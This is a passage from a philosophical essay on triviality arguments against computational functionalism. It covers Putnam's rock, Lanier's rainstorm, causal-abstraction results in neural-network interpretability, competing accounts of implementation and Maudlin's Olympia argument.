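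It's much less clear whether the reply shows that gravel has no mind. The triviality argument requires only that a mapping exist, whether or not it is useful. Someone who accepts the simple mapping account and thinks the right computation is enough for pain can't avoid the conclusion that gravel feels pain by pointing out that nobody learns anything from it, since the same is true of most pain in the world.

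In the discussion under Manheim's post, one commenter objects that a finished mapping does nothing, so any activity must be happening in the popcorn (another object used in this argument). Manheim answers that the computation happened earlier, when somebody worked out the mapping. The commenter replies that a brain doesn't need anyone to interpret it to be conscious, so if computation is all that matters, the popcorn shouldn't either. Manheim can fairly say that we could write a mapping for a brain without first working out all its thoughts somewhere else. But that is a difference in what it takes to write the two mappings, and he needs a further premise to conclude that the brain and the popcorn differ in experience. When another commenter said that Manheim's argument wasn't a refutation, he conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong, but maintained that the narrower claims about walls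 and popcorn were false.

A functionalist can supply the premise by making simplicity, or the limit on the translator's work, part of the definition of implementation. The storm then doesn't implement the brain's program. This is reasonable, since functionalists never had to accept the simple mapping account. But Aaronson and Millhouse defend their conditions as ways of telling which computation a system performs, and a functionalist needs a separate argument to show that the same conditions determine which systems are conscious. Choi explicitly leaves consciousness out of his theory.

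Schweizer holds that how we interpret a device always depends partly on our purposes, and that this makes computation unsuitable as a basis for consciousness. He is more hopeful about computation as a basis for belief. To believe that snow is white, you have to be ready to say "yes" if someone asks whether it is white, "no" if they ask whether it is green, and "white" if they ask what colour it is. An interpretation that fits only one conversation therefore leaves out most of what it takes to have the belief. It isn't obvious that a moment of pain depends on other occasions in the same way.

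## What happened when the claim was tested on neural networks?

Nobody can record every molecule in a wall, so philosophers have had to argue about mappings that no one could write out in full. Artificial neural networks are much easier to study. A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes it through layers, each calculating a new list from the previous one. Researchers call the positions in these lists neurons and the numbers activations. They can read every activation and change any of them during a run.

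Researchers can't look up how a neural network solves a problem, because nobody wrote its algorithm. Training adjusts the network's calculations automatically until its answers are right. To find out which algorithm a trained network uses, researchers therefore need a definition of what it means to implement an algorithm, and one popular definition is much stricter than the simple mapping account.

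### Swapping a value in mid-run

Under this definition, called causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if we can match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables so that changing a part has the same effect on the network's output as changing the matching variable has on the algorithm's output.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. You see two pairs of objects and have to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

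To test whether a network uses this algorithm, we run it on two inputs, the base and the source. We then run it on the base again, but replace the activations that are supposed to hold the result for the second pair with their values from the source run.

| Run | First pair | Second pair | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | circle, circle | star, star | Yes | Yes | Alike |
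| Source | circle, square | star, moon | No | No | Alike |
| Base with one value from the source | circle, circle | star, star | Yes | No (copied) | Not alike |

Both ordinary runs give the answer "alike", so the network can't pass by repeating the answer from one of them. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and measure the percentage of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They call this interchange intervention accuracy.

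This looks like a good way to exclude post-hoc mappings. It tests experimentally the kind of counterfactual that Chalmers added to the definition of implementation, and it covers the intermediate steps as well as the inputs and outputs.

### Any algorithm that gives the right answers

A trained network rarely stores an intermediate result in a dedicated neuron. Geiger and colleagues report that in one network trained on the pairs task, no sets of neurons matched the algorithm's variables directly. They found the algorithm only after applying a rotation, which replaces the activations with new variables, each a weighted sum of many activations. Researchers find suitable weights through further training, which adjusts this map until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm requires. The map has to be reversible because, after swapping one of the new variables, researchers must convert everything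 back into activations before the network can continue.

A rotation is a simple kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences and digital images can.
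2. Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there are some activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

If we ignore the rounding of numbers, the second condition almost certainly holds for newly created transformers, the type of network used in language models. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice. The fifth requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, so the result is more limited than the slogan "any network can be mapped to any algorithm" suggests.

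The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In a given layer, each input produces its own set of activations. The map turns these into new variables. On every variable, each input gets a code number that no other input has, so any one variable is enough to identify the whole input. This is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs in the list.

Suppose we copy one variable from the source run into the base run. The copied variable has the code for the source, while the spare one still has the code for the base. No single input would produce this combination, so the map hasn't assigned any activations to it. We can work out from the two codes what the algorithm would output after the swap, which in our example is "not alike". We then choose some unused activations that make the network output "not alike" and assign them to the combination. There are infinitely many such activations,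 so we can do the same for every possible swap.

The network passes every test, but only because we looked up the answers first. The intervention test doesn't prevent this because the map also determines what counts as an intervention. "Change the result for the second pair" is an instruction about the algorithm, and we use the map to translate it into an instruction about activations. If the map can be as complicated as we like, the translation can include the answer, just as the storm's key included the square root of 41.

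Chalmers's false implementations needed records that soon became too large to fit in the universe. In the proof about neural networks, a single real number can hold the whole record because its digits are endless. Real computers round each activation to a limited number of digits, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the networks that people run. It therefore matters whether anyone can find such maps in practice.

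### Networks that can't do the task

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The first used individual neurons as they were, the second used rotations, and the third was a reversible neural network whose complexity they could vary.

The first test used the pairs task and a small network with three layers of 16 neurons, which got over 99% of the answers right. With rotations, the algorithm that makes two comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse. A researcher might have concluded that the network makes its comparisons early on. With the complex maps, the same algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the evidence for that conclusion disappeared.

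They also tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy on one of these, for a question with only two possible answers.

The second task was closer to ordinary language. The network reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. The researchers used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Only those with 160 million or more learned the task.

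The complex maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was 100% accurate even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the two smallest models, the match was worse after training. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map it appeared to be using the algorithm from the start.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In these tests, a network can follow an algorithm perfectly even when it can't produce the algorithm's answers on its own. This is possible because researchers train the map on the correct answers, and the map determines which activations the network continues with after a swap. The map can learn to produce activations that lead to the right name. If the source and the base were the same sentence, the swap would change nothing, and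 the untrained network would do as badly as before.

Not every attempt succeeded. One proposed algorithm for the pairs task copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in the next step. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on it, although the network's activations seemed to contain the necessary information. Sutter and colleagues think their complex map wasn't powerful enough. Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that even elaborate networks couldn't learn the required interventions, which fairly describes this case but not the 100% results.

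### New names and new shapes

The maps for the language task worked on new sentences as long as the names in them had appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than where the network represents their order.

This suggests a way to tell an algorithm discovered in a network from one imposed on it. Geiger and colleagues develop the idea, but they first concede that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map, however strange, makes interventions on the network match interventions on the algorithm. With such a map, we can control the network and correctly predict what would happen if we changed any of the algorithm's variables. The researchers find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we cared only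 about a fixed list of inputs to one network at one moment.

Their example is a circuit for the pairs task that never compares the second pair separately. One part checks whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. We can still define "the second pair matches" as "these two parts give the same output", which is always correct. But changing a variable of the algorithm can then require rebuilding the circuit. To set the result for the first pair to "matches", we would have to fix the first part's output and rewire the second part so that it used only the last two objects. By their definition, the circuit implements the ordinary algorithm, provided we allow this kind of redefinition.

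They deny that this makes the algorithm a good *explanation* of what the circuit does. We nearly always want an explanation to help us predict how a system will behave in cases we haven't seen, or after further training. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and our explanation is that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to manage pairs of arrows without learning a new method. If she can't manage them, our explanation was wrong, or at least covered less than we thought.

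For such predictions to work, the parts that we match to the algorithm must be "native to how the system works". Geiger and colleagues see this as a reason to use rotations and other linear maps, since later layers can easily use a weighted sum. They cite work by Huang and others, who used linear maps to find variables in language models and could then predict which variations of a task the models would handle. If the task is to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, a variation might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

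We can't simply require linear maps, because researchers have trained small networks that store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear map reveals. Geiger and colleagues knew of no similar case in a large language model, and they expect the right restriction to vary from one kind of system to another. Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps became more accurate during training roughly as the model's performance improved. This inclined them to trust linear maps here, though they admit they can't justify that formally.

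### The man is, the woman are

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with one added neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Elsewhere in the model, a direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a new variable. Swapping this variable between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are". The model therefore appears to make verbs plural after feminine subjects, although it has never done so.

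The researchers found a variable of this kind in an ordinary Pythia model with no extra neuron. Their maps were only slightly more flexible than rotations, because they could also stretch or skew two of the new variables. The researchers also proved that invertible linear maps can always make such a connection if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

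The same thing can happen with a more plausible algorithm than that rule about verbs. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, has a variable for the carried one, replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible maps produced this change, but rotations didn't.

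Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two-dimensional part of the activations where they had used the map to find the variable. If the model had been using that part to carry, its accuracy at addition should have dropped sharply, but it fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. This isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. But the researchers could also link the same carrying signal to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, and there is no reason to think that the model carries anything except tens.

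These maps worked on examples kept out of training, so success on new examples isn't always enough. It also matters whether the algorithm predicts what the model does when nobody interferes. The rule about feminine subjects fails this check because the model doesn't normally write "the woman are". The carrying algorithm predicts the right sums, and only a deletion cast doubt on it.

### Back to Putnam and the rainstorm

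The theorem's closest precursor is Putnam's argument that functionalism reduces to behaviourism. Chalmers repaired that argument by adding an input memory, and the theorem extends it to algorithms with several variables and to tests that interfere with those variables one at a time.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that it probably also defeats every earlier causal account of implementation. That claim seems too strong, because Chalmers requires each part of the computation to have its own region of the physical system, whereas these maps let every neuron contribute to every variable. But his requirement is a problem for interpretability researchers, because it could also exclude a trained network whose algorithm can be found only by rotating its activations.

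The theorem doesn't support the claim that a rainstorm runs your brain's program, because it applies only to networks that already give the right answers, and a storm doesn't answer questions. The experiments come closer to the rainstorm case, because an untrained network contains no information about Juana and Kristi and the map supplies it.

Neither the theorem nor the reply to it is about consciousness. Geiger and colleagues say that what counts as a good explanation depends partly on the interests of the people who want it. That is reasonable for someone studying how a language model adds, but a functionalist can't use the same standard to decide whether the model is in pain. If she adopts their minimal definition and allows every reversible map, however, any sufficiently large network that behaved exactly as you do, and met the theorem's other conditions, would implement every algorithm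 that could produce your behaviour. That would include whichever algorithm she thinks makes you conscious.

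## Which stricter definition of computation excludes the rainstorm, and at what cost?

A functionalist who wants to exclude the rainstorm can add a requirement to the simple mapping account. Philosophers have proposed that a computing system must have the right purpose, represent something, carry the right information or have a user. Any of these requirements excludes Lanier's storm, but each creates a difficulty, usually about brains. Milder requirements create less difficulty, but more systems meet them.

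### Does the solar system compute the laws of motion?

The counterfactual account, which Campbell and Yang defend, requires a fixed mapping to give the right output for every input the system might have had. This mild requirement excludes mappings that fit only a single run, but it implies that every deterministic system computes something. Let the input be the positions, speeds and masses of the planets today, and the output their positions a year from now. Wherever the planets had started, they would have moved as the laws of motion require. So the solar system computes the laws of motion, and a deterministic storm computes the laws that govern its air and water.

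Copeland finds it ludicrous to say that the solar system computes. He thinks a computer needs both an algorithm and an architecture, meaning the parts and basic operations that the algorithm uses. For example, one algorithm for calculating planetary motion shifts binary digits along a register, but the solar system has no registers. He challenges anyone who thinks it computes to describe its architecture and algorithm.

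Campbell and Yang answer with a ring of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, plus a marked cell that shows where the ring begins. At every step, a table of rules sets each cell's next digit based on the state of the whole ring. They imagine rulers along two axes through the Sun, divided into positive and negative bars. In their example, three rulers on each axis give the Earth's position as 110000. If the Earth's next position is 011000, six rules turn one string into the other. More rulers could record the other planets, their speeds and their masses, to any precision. Astronomers can write the rules in advance, and the rules would still hold if God moved the planets somewhere else, so the solar system computes by Copeland's own definition.

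The match is only approximate, however. Two positions of the Earth within the same bar can lead to different bars a moment later, and a rule can specify only one. Finer bars reduce this problem but don't remove it. The gates in a chip stop small differences from building up by pushing a slightly low or high voltage back towards its standard value, but nothing corrects the planets' positions in this way. The table of rules is also suspiciously large. Six digits have 64 possible strings, which require 384 rules, and each extra digit more than doubles the number. Copeland could reasonably object that the table lists what the solar system does without giving a method for working it out.

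Campbell and Yang conclude that the solar system computes but doesn't think, because it computes the wrong things. They agree that nobody would ordinarily call it a computer, but point out that a theory of mind needs a technical notion of computation, which can differ from the everyday one. This seems right. But a functionalist who follows them can't rely only on a condition about inputs and outputs, because Aaronson's waterfall satisfies it. She also needs something like Chalmers's requirement that separate parts of the automaton correspond to separate parts of the system.

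### Computing as a purpose

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, which he set out at length in 2015, excludes the solar system altogether. On this account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate its states according to a rule. "Function" here means purpose, as pumping blood is the function of a heart. The rule must also be medium-independent, meaning it concerns only differences between the states, not what they are made of. A stomach has a function, but digestion depends on the chemistry of food, so a stomach doesn't compute. A storm may water a farmer's field, but going through the steps of WordStar is not its function.

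The main drawback is that someone must explain what gives a thing its purpose. A laptop gets its purpose from the people who design and use it, but a brain needs another source. Piccinini's theory bases a thing's purpose on what it contributes to the goals of organisms. Campbell and Yang call it "heroic" to assume that any theory of objective purposes will work, given how long philosophers have struggled to produce one. Shagrir agrees with Piccinini that medium-independence isn't enough for computation, but doubts that purpose is the missing requirement.

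Requiring a computing system to have a purpose creates a problem for functionalists. Lightning could, by an enormous coincidence, strike a swamp and assemble an exact copy of your brain. If brains get their purposes from evolution, the copy has none, so it doesn't compute and, on a functionalist view, doesn't think, even though every cell in it does what the matching cell in your brain does. A theory that bases purpose on present contributions to survival rather than on history may avoid this result. Even then, whether something computes depends partly on facts outside the system.

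### No computation without representation

On Shagrir's semantic account, a system computes only if it implements some formal structure, some of its physical states represent things, and the relation between its inputs and outputs mirrors a relation between the things they represent. One of his examples is the brain circuit that holds the eyes in position, which receives signals representing the eye's velocity and produces signals representing its position. Position is the integral of velocity, and the circuit integrates its input, so its output is related to its input as the eye's position is to its velocity. Rocks and hurricanes don't compute, according to Shagrir, because their states don't represent anything.

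Lanier could reply that with the right key, the raindrops represent whatever he likes. Shagrir allows that a laptop's states can get their meaning from its users, but he also holds that representations in a computing system can be correct or incorrect. A calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong, whereas Lanier's storm could never be wrong, because he would write the key to fit whatever the rain did. So Shagrir has grounds for refusing to count the drops as representations, even when someone interprets them.

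A common objection to the semantic account is that it is circular. Many philosophers hope to explain how thoughts can be about things by saying what the brain computes. If computing already requires states that are about things, the explanation assumes what it was supposed to explain. Shagrir answers that such a theory must also explain representation in some other way, perhaps by the causes that make a brain cell fire. He thinks it was always a mistake to expect computation alone to explain it. Campbell and Yang reject the semantic account more quickly, because they take it to require a person who interprets the system. Their objection doesn't apply to the version in Shagrir's 2022 book, where brain states can have meanings that no observer gives them.

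This account protects functionalists less than they might hope. Shagrir requires meaning for *computation* but not for *implementation*. He points out that a functionalist could keep her view by saying that a mind needs only the right implementation. But then the requirement about meaning would no longer exclude the storm, and she would again need conditions like Chalmers's to exclude it.

### The same information and no more

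In 2024, Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed the robust mapping account, which doesn't mention purposes or meanings. They require each physical state to carry the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state it corresponds to.

Putnam's rock and the machine with rules P → Q, Q → R and R → Q illustrate this. If you know only that the machine is in Q, you can't tell whether it came from P or R. Putnam lets Q correspond to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". But if the rock is in s₂, you know it came from s₁, which counts as P, and if it's in s₄, it came from s₃, which counts as R. The rock's states therefore contain information about the run that Q doesn't, so the mapping fails. A storm whose complete state is different every second has the same problem, because you can tell from each state exactly how far the run has got.

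Ordinary computers also carry information that is not in the program's current state. The temperature of a chip, for example, might show that it was working hard a minute ago. So the account has to treat some physical differences as irrelevant, and somebody could try to choose them to suit the storm. This would be difficult for Putnam's rock, because to ignore the difference between s₂ and s₄ we would need a physical feature that they share and s₃ lacks, and there may be no such feature apart from the label we gave them.

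Anderson and Piccinini also describe a stricter standard, on which people must be able to use the system to compute with inputs of their choice. The system must do all the computing itself, with none of it done by a device that encodes the inputs or reads the outputs. Aaronson's waterfall would fail this test if he is right about the translating program. But Anderson and Piccinini don't require every computing system to be usable, so a machine too large for anyone to operate could still compute.

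### Computing needs a user

In 2014, Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon defined computing as using a physical system to find out the result of an abstract calculation. Their definition requires a user, who encodes a problem in the system's physical state, lets the system run, and decodes the final state as an answer. She also needs a well-tested theory of the device so that she can trust an answer she hasn't checked. This excludes the rainstorm because nobody encodes a problem in it. Lanier only decodes the rainstorm, and he needs the brain's program to make the decoding key.

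This definition fits laptops very well. It implies that the solar system would begin to compute if someone used it to solve equations, and would stop when they stopped using it, even though the planets' motion wouldn't change. The definition is harder to apply to brains, because nobody enters problems into them. The four researchers allow for users that aren't human, so perhaps the whole animal uses its brain. But if a user must already have a mind, a functionalist can't explain minds as the result of computing.

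### Leaving the definition loose

André Curtis-Trudel and Schweizer don't think we need a stricter general definition. In his 2024 work on computation and context, Curtis-Trudel borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege. If someone hands you a pile of playing cards and asks "how many?", the answer might be 52 cards or one pack. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once you know what to count, you can get the number wrong.

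Curtis-Trudel says a system likewise implements an automaton only relative to a way of labelling its states. Engineers have good reason to label a chip's states by voltage, because they build it with one stable voltage near zero and another at about two or three volts. With those labels fixed, a test can show that a chip does not compute AND. The labels that suit a visual system refer to things like the firing rates of neurons, which a rock doesn't have. Even if the rock runs the same program under some other labels, those labels don't help someone studying vision.

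The drawback is that there may be no single answer to which things compute. Suppose the best labels for chips mention only voltages, and the best labels for brains also mention chemistry. Then, relative to the labels for chips, brains might not compute. Curtis-Trudel accepts this. In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, a comment on Anderson and Piccinini's work, he doubts that sorting systems into those that compute and those that don't adds much to our understanding of computation in science. He may be right about engineers and psychologists, but a functionalist who wants to know whether a rock is in pain has no given set of labels to use.

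Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, accepts that a bucket of water runs the program of a human mind but denies that it therefore has a mind. He compares minds with tectonic plates. Geologists have no simple rule for exactly when a mass of rock counts as a plate, and biologists have none for when a collection of cells counts as a brain. Mental abilities vary by degrees from amoebas to apes. So he sees no reason to expect running a certain program to be enough to turn mindless matter into a mind.

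Schweizer would have scientists begin with what they want to explain, such as people's use of language, and consider only mappings that fit it. To describe a Coke machine as an automaton, we take its inputs to be actual coins and its outputs to be cans of Coke, and we can't reinterpret a can as a flask of vodka. The steps of the automaton must also follow the causal steps inside the machine. A good theory of the brain would then predict both what a person says next and what state the brain enters next. If someone objected that a bucket runs the same program, Schweizer would reply, "Yes, and so what?", because the bucket doesn't do anything that needs a psychological explanation.

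This is a convincing defence of cognitive science, but it gives up computational functionalism. Schweizer's standard for computational explanation also excludes a lot of current neuroscience. Scientists say that the eye circuit integrates velocity, but they haven't specified the steps it uses, so he doubts that the explanation is computational. He raises the same objection about the internal maps that rats use to navigate.

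The following table shows which of five things compute under each view. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, since the philosophers don't discuss every case.

| Account | Rainstorm | Wall | Solar system | Laptop | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Yes, almost anything | Yes, almost anything | Yes, almost anything | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual | Its own physics | Its own physics | The laws of motion | Yes | Yes |
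| Mechanistic | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if that is part of its function |
| Semantic | No | No | No, unless its states represent something | Yes | Yes |
| Robust mapping | Not a program we pick afterwards | Not a program we pick afterwards | Only if a mapping passes the test | Yes | Only if a mapping passes the test |
| Encoding and decoding | No | No | Only if someone uses it to compute | Yes, in use | Only if something counts as its user |
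| Contextual | Not under useful labels | Not under useful labels | Depends on the inquiry | Yes, under engineers' labels | Yes, if neuroscientists' labels fit |

### One gate, two computations

Even after we exclude storms and walls, a well-made circuit can fit two descriptions. The gate we saw earlier computes AND or OR depending on whether a high voltage means 1 or 0. Shagrir's version is harder to dismiss because a high voltage always means 1 and a low voltage always means 0. His gate has three levels, low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts), and the only choice is whether to group the middle level with the low one or with the high one.

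| Inputs (in either order) | Output | If middle counts as 0 | If middle counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND if the middle voltage level counts as 0 and OR if it counts as 1. Nobody wrote either set of labels after the fact, and both are correct for every possible input. Each set assigns 0 to a single range of voltages and 1 to another, whereas Putnam's labels group scattered states together.

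We can build larger devices in the same way. Shagrir combines this gate with a second one, which computes XOR (exactly one input is 1) if the middle level counts as 0 and OR if it counts as 1. An AND gate and an XOR gate together can add two binary digits. If both inputs are high, the outputs are high and middle. If we count the middle level as 0, we read the outputs as 10, binary for two, so the device has added 1 and 1. If we count it as 1, we read them as 11, and the device is two OR gates.

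Shagrir uses these cases to argue for the semantic account. If the low and middle voltages both represent apples and the high voltage represents oranges, we should group low with middle, and the gate computes AND. If the middle voltage instead represents oranges, the gate computes OR. He also imagines moving a sensor from a visual task to an auditory one, where its middle voltage has a different meaning. He thinks the sensor would then compute something different, even though nothing inside it had changed.

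Piccinini would instead look at what the circuit is connected to, such as a keyboard and a display, or sense organs and muscles. Anderson and Piccinini allow one system to run several computations at once, as long as each passes their test.

### Could one brain have two minds?

In his 2012 article, Shagrir turns this into an argument against computational functionalism. Suppose running a certain automaton is enough to have a mind, and an engineer builds that automaton from three-level gates. The same machine would then also run a second automaton with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. If running the second were also enough to have a mind, one machine would have two minds.

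They could even be two copies of one mind. Shagrir describes a three-level gate that computes AND under both groupings. When both inputs are in the middle range, the output is too, so the gate turns 0, 0 into 0 under one grouping and 1, 1 into 1 under the other. A machine built from such gates might run the same program twice at once, in two different states. One mind could see a red ball while the other saw a blue one, and neither would have to know about the other.

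Shagrir admits that he has no proof, partly because nobody knows which automata would be enough for a mind. Three levels also restrict what the engineer can do. For example, no three-level gate can compute NOT under both groupings, because a middle input would require a high output when middle counts as 0 and a low output when it counts as 1. With four levels, a single wire can carry two independent binary digits, one for each program. At least one program's labels would have to group levels that aren't next to each other, such as the first and the fourth, but the engineer could fix the labels in advance. Some memory chips already use four levels to store two digits in each cell.

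Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter can have more than one mind, and suggests that a powerful future computer might have two because it is running two complex AI programs at once. The four-level machine seems to be such a case, with two programs sharing the same wires.

Shagrir thinks the second mind makes functionalism less plausible. Suppose the machine has an arm that moves only when it receives a high voltage. A program that counts the middle voltage as 1 would sometimes output a command to move the arm when the arm stayed still. The second mind would have false beliefs about its body, and its decisions would have no effect on anything. This is strange but not contradictory, and it is a much smaller problem for functionalism than having to attribute a mind to every storm.

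The second mind is hard to rule out. We could count only the most detailed automaton, which for the gate in the table is the three-valued one. Shagrir objects that you would then no longer have a mind if some of your neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

We could also use the arm's movement to decide which program is real. But another arm might move quickly, slowly or not at all, and we would have to choose whether slow movement counts as 1. If we define the outputs by their physical make-up, a robot with metal arms can never have the same kind of mind as a person. And if a program produces a mind only when it interacts with its surroundings in the right way, functionalists have to give up the claim they set out to defend, that running the program is enough for a mind.

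Sprevak examines the triviality arguments of Hinckfuss, Searle and Putnam, along with Chalmers's improved version of Putnam's. He concludes that they rule out the simple mapping account, although some are much better than others. He thinks more sophisticated theories can defeat the arguments, but that every such defence has a drawback. He welcomes the arguments because they let us measure how serious each theory's drawbacks are.

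He tentatively proposes pluralism about implementation, which means giving up the search for one definition that serves every purpose. A neuroscientist could then use a definition based on representation, while someone trying to explain representation itself could use a different one to avoid circularity. This is sensible advice for scientists, who can choose a definition to suit their question. But if a machine runs a mind's program on one definition and not on another, a functionalist still has to say which definition decides whether the machine feels anything.

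## Does consciousness need causal interaction, or only the right structure?

Whether a device computes something depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, but whether you have a toothache seems to depend only on what is happening in your head at the time. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* presents this mismatch as the core of the triviality problem and points out that it remains even if we find a definition of implementation that excludes rocks. A functionalist may say that a storm isn't running your mind because it would have behaved wrongly in other circumstances. She then has to explain why circumstances that never arose affect how anything feels.

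### What would a storm need?

There are four main views about what a system needs to have your experiences. On the trace view, it only has to go through the right sequence of states under some mapping. The counterfactual view adds that it must be organised so that it would have responded correctly if its inputs or state had been different. On the causal view, its parts must actually cause one another's states in the right pattern while the experience lasts. On the physical view, experience depends on the causal powers of the hardware or tissue, so two systems running the same program can differ in whether they feel anything.

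| View | Rainstorm | Recording of your brain | Asteroid swarm | Computer simulation of your brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Has your mind | Has your mind | Has your mind | Has your mind |
| Counterfactual | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't | Does, if it runs the right program |
| Causal | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't, unless its pulls match your brain's signals | Does, if influence through a processor counts |
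| Physical | Doesn't, whatever the mapping | Doesn't | Doesn't, though it might have some experience of its own | Depends on the hardware |

Suppose a scanner records every firing of every neuron in your brain for an hour, and a machine plays the recording back. The states come in the right order, so on the trace view the playback repeats that hour. But frame 7 doesn't cause frame 8. If someone painted over frame 7, frame 8 would look the same. The playback therefore fails on both the counterfactual view and the causal view.

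Someone could even make a recording out of living neurons. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which scientists cut the connections between the neurons of a brain, attach to each neuron a cartridge that stimulates it exactly when its neighbours would have, and then scatter the neurons across the universe. On the trace view, the experience continues because every neuron still fires on time. Maudlin replies that a computationalist needn't accept this, because a neuron would now fire even if the neighbours that used to trigger it didn't, so the scattered neurons no longer run the brain's program.

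Raindrops affect each other a little, since they collide and stir the air, and Lanier's asteroids attract each other. But neither interact in the pattern that neurons do. When one neuron excites another, the second needn't affect the first, whereas any two asteroids pull on each other equally hard. Each asteroid also pulls on all the others all the time, while a neuron signals to a limited number of others, mostly when it fires. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if whole groups of asteroids affected one another as neurons do.

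In a computer simulation of your brain, one number in memory might stand for the state of neuron A and another for the state of neuron B. The processor reads A's number and uses it to change B's, so A's number affects B's, but only through the processor. Someone who holds the causal view has to decide whether it matters that this influence is indirect. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that calling something a simulation doesn't settle whether it is conscious, and that a critic has to say which feature of the brain the simulation lacks and why consciousness requires that feature.

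### Olympia

Maudlin's paper contains the best-known argument against the counterfactual view. He tries to show that anyone who thinks consciousness is a matter of computation must reject at least one of three plausible claims:

1. For any conscious experience, there is some program and some input such that every machine running that program on that input has the experience while it does so.
2. Nothing is conscious unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
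3. If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity during a period, they have the same experiences during that period, if they have any.

He calls the last claim the supervenience thesis. It implies that you can't start or stop a toothache by putting an object nearby that doesn't interact with anything.

Maudlin says he doesn't understand how water moving through pipes could produce a toothache, but he doesn't understand how neurons do it either, so he doesn't rely on the feeling that machines made of odd materials couldn't be conscious. He asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?"

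Tim Maudlin starts with a complicated clockwork machine called Klara, which runs a program that supposedly produces a toothache. Klara is a Turing machine, so it reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough is a 1 and an empty one is a 0. For one particular starting arrangement of water, we can work out in advance which trough Klara will visit at each step and what it will do there.

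We now rearrange the troughs in the order of Klara's visits. If she returns to an earlier trough, we put a second trough at the later position and connect the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. With a map of the changes, Klara can still run the program.

The next machine, Olympia, begins as a moving arm with a hose. It travels along the row from left to right, filling some troughs and knocking the drain plugs out of others. For a run of four steps, it might do this:

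| Step | Trough | Water on arrival | What the arm does | Water afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | Full | Empties it | Empty |
| 1 | Second | Full | Nothing | Full |
| 2 | Third | Empty | Fills it | Full |
| 3 | First again, through the pipe | Empty | Fills it | Full |

The arm makes the same changes to the water as Klara would, in the same order, but its movements don't depend on what is in the troughs. If the second trough had been empty, Klara might have done something quite different, while the arm would have carried on as before. At most, the arm computes a function that always gives the same output. The second claim therefore implies that the arm isn't conscious, and a functionalist can agree with the argument up to this point.

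Maudlin then adds machinery to restore the missing counterfactuals. A latch holds a float in each trough at the level the water should have when the arm arrives, and the arm releases the latch as it passes. If the water is at that level, the float stays still. Otherwise, the float moves and pulls a chain that removes a wooden block from the gears of a spare copy of Klara. Another chain stops the arm, and the copy can take over immediately because the builder has frozen it in the state the program should be in at that step. The four-step run needs five copies, one for each step and one to carry on afterwards.

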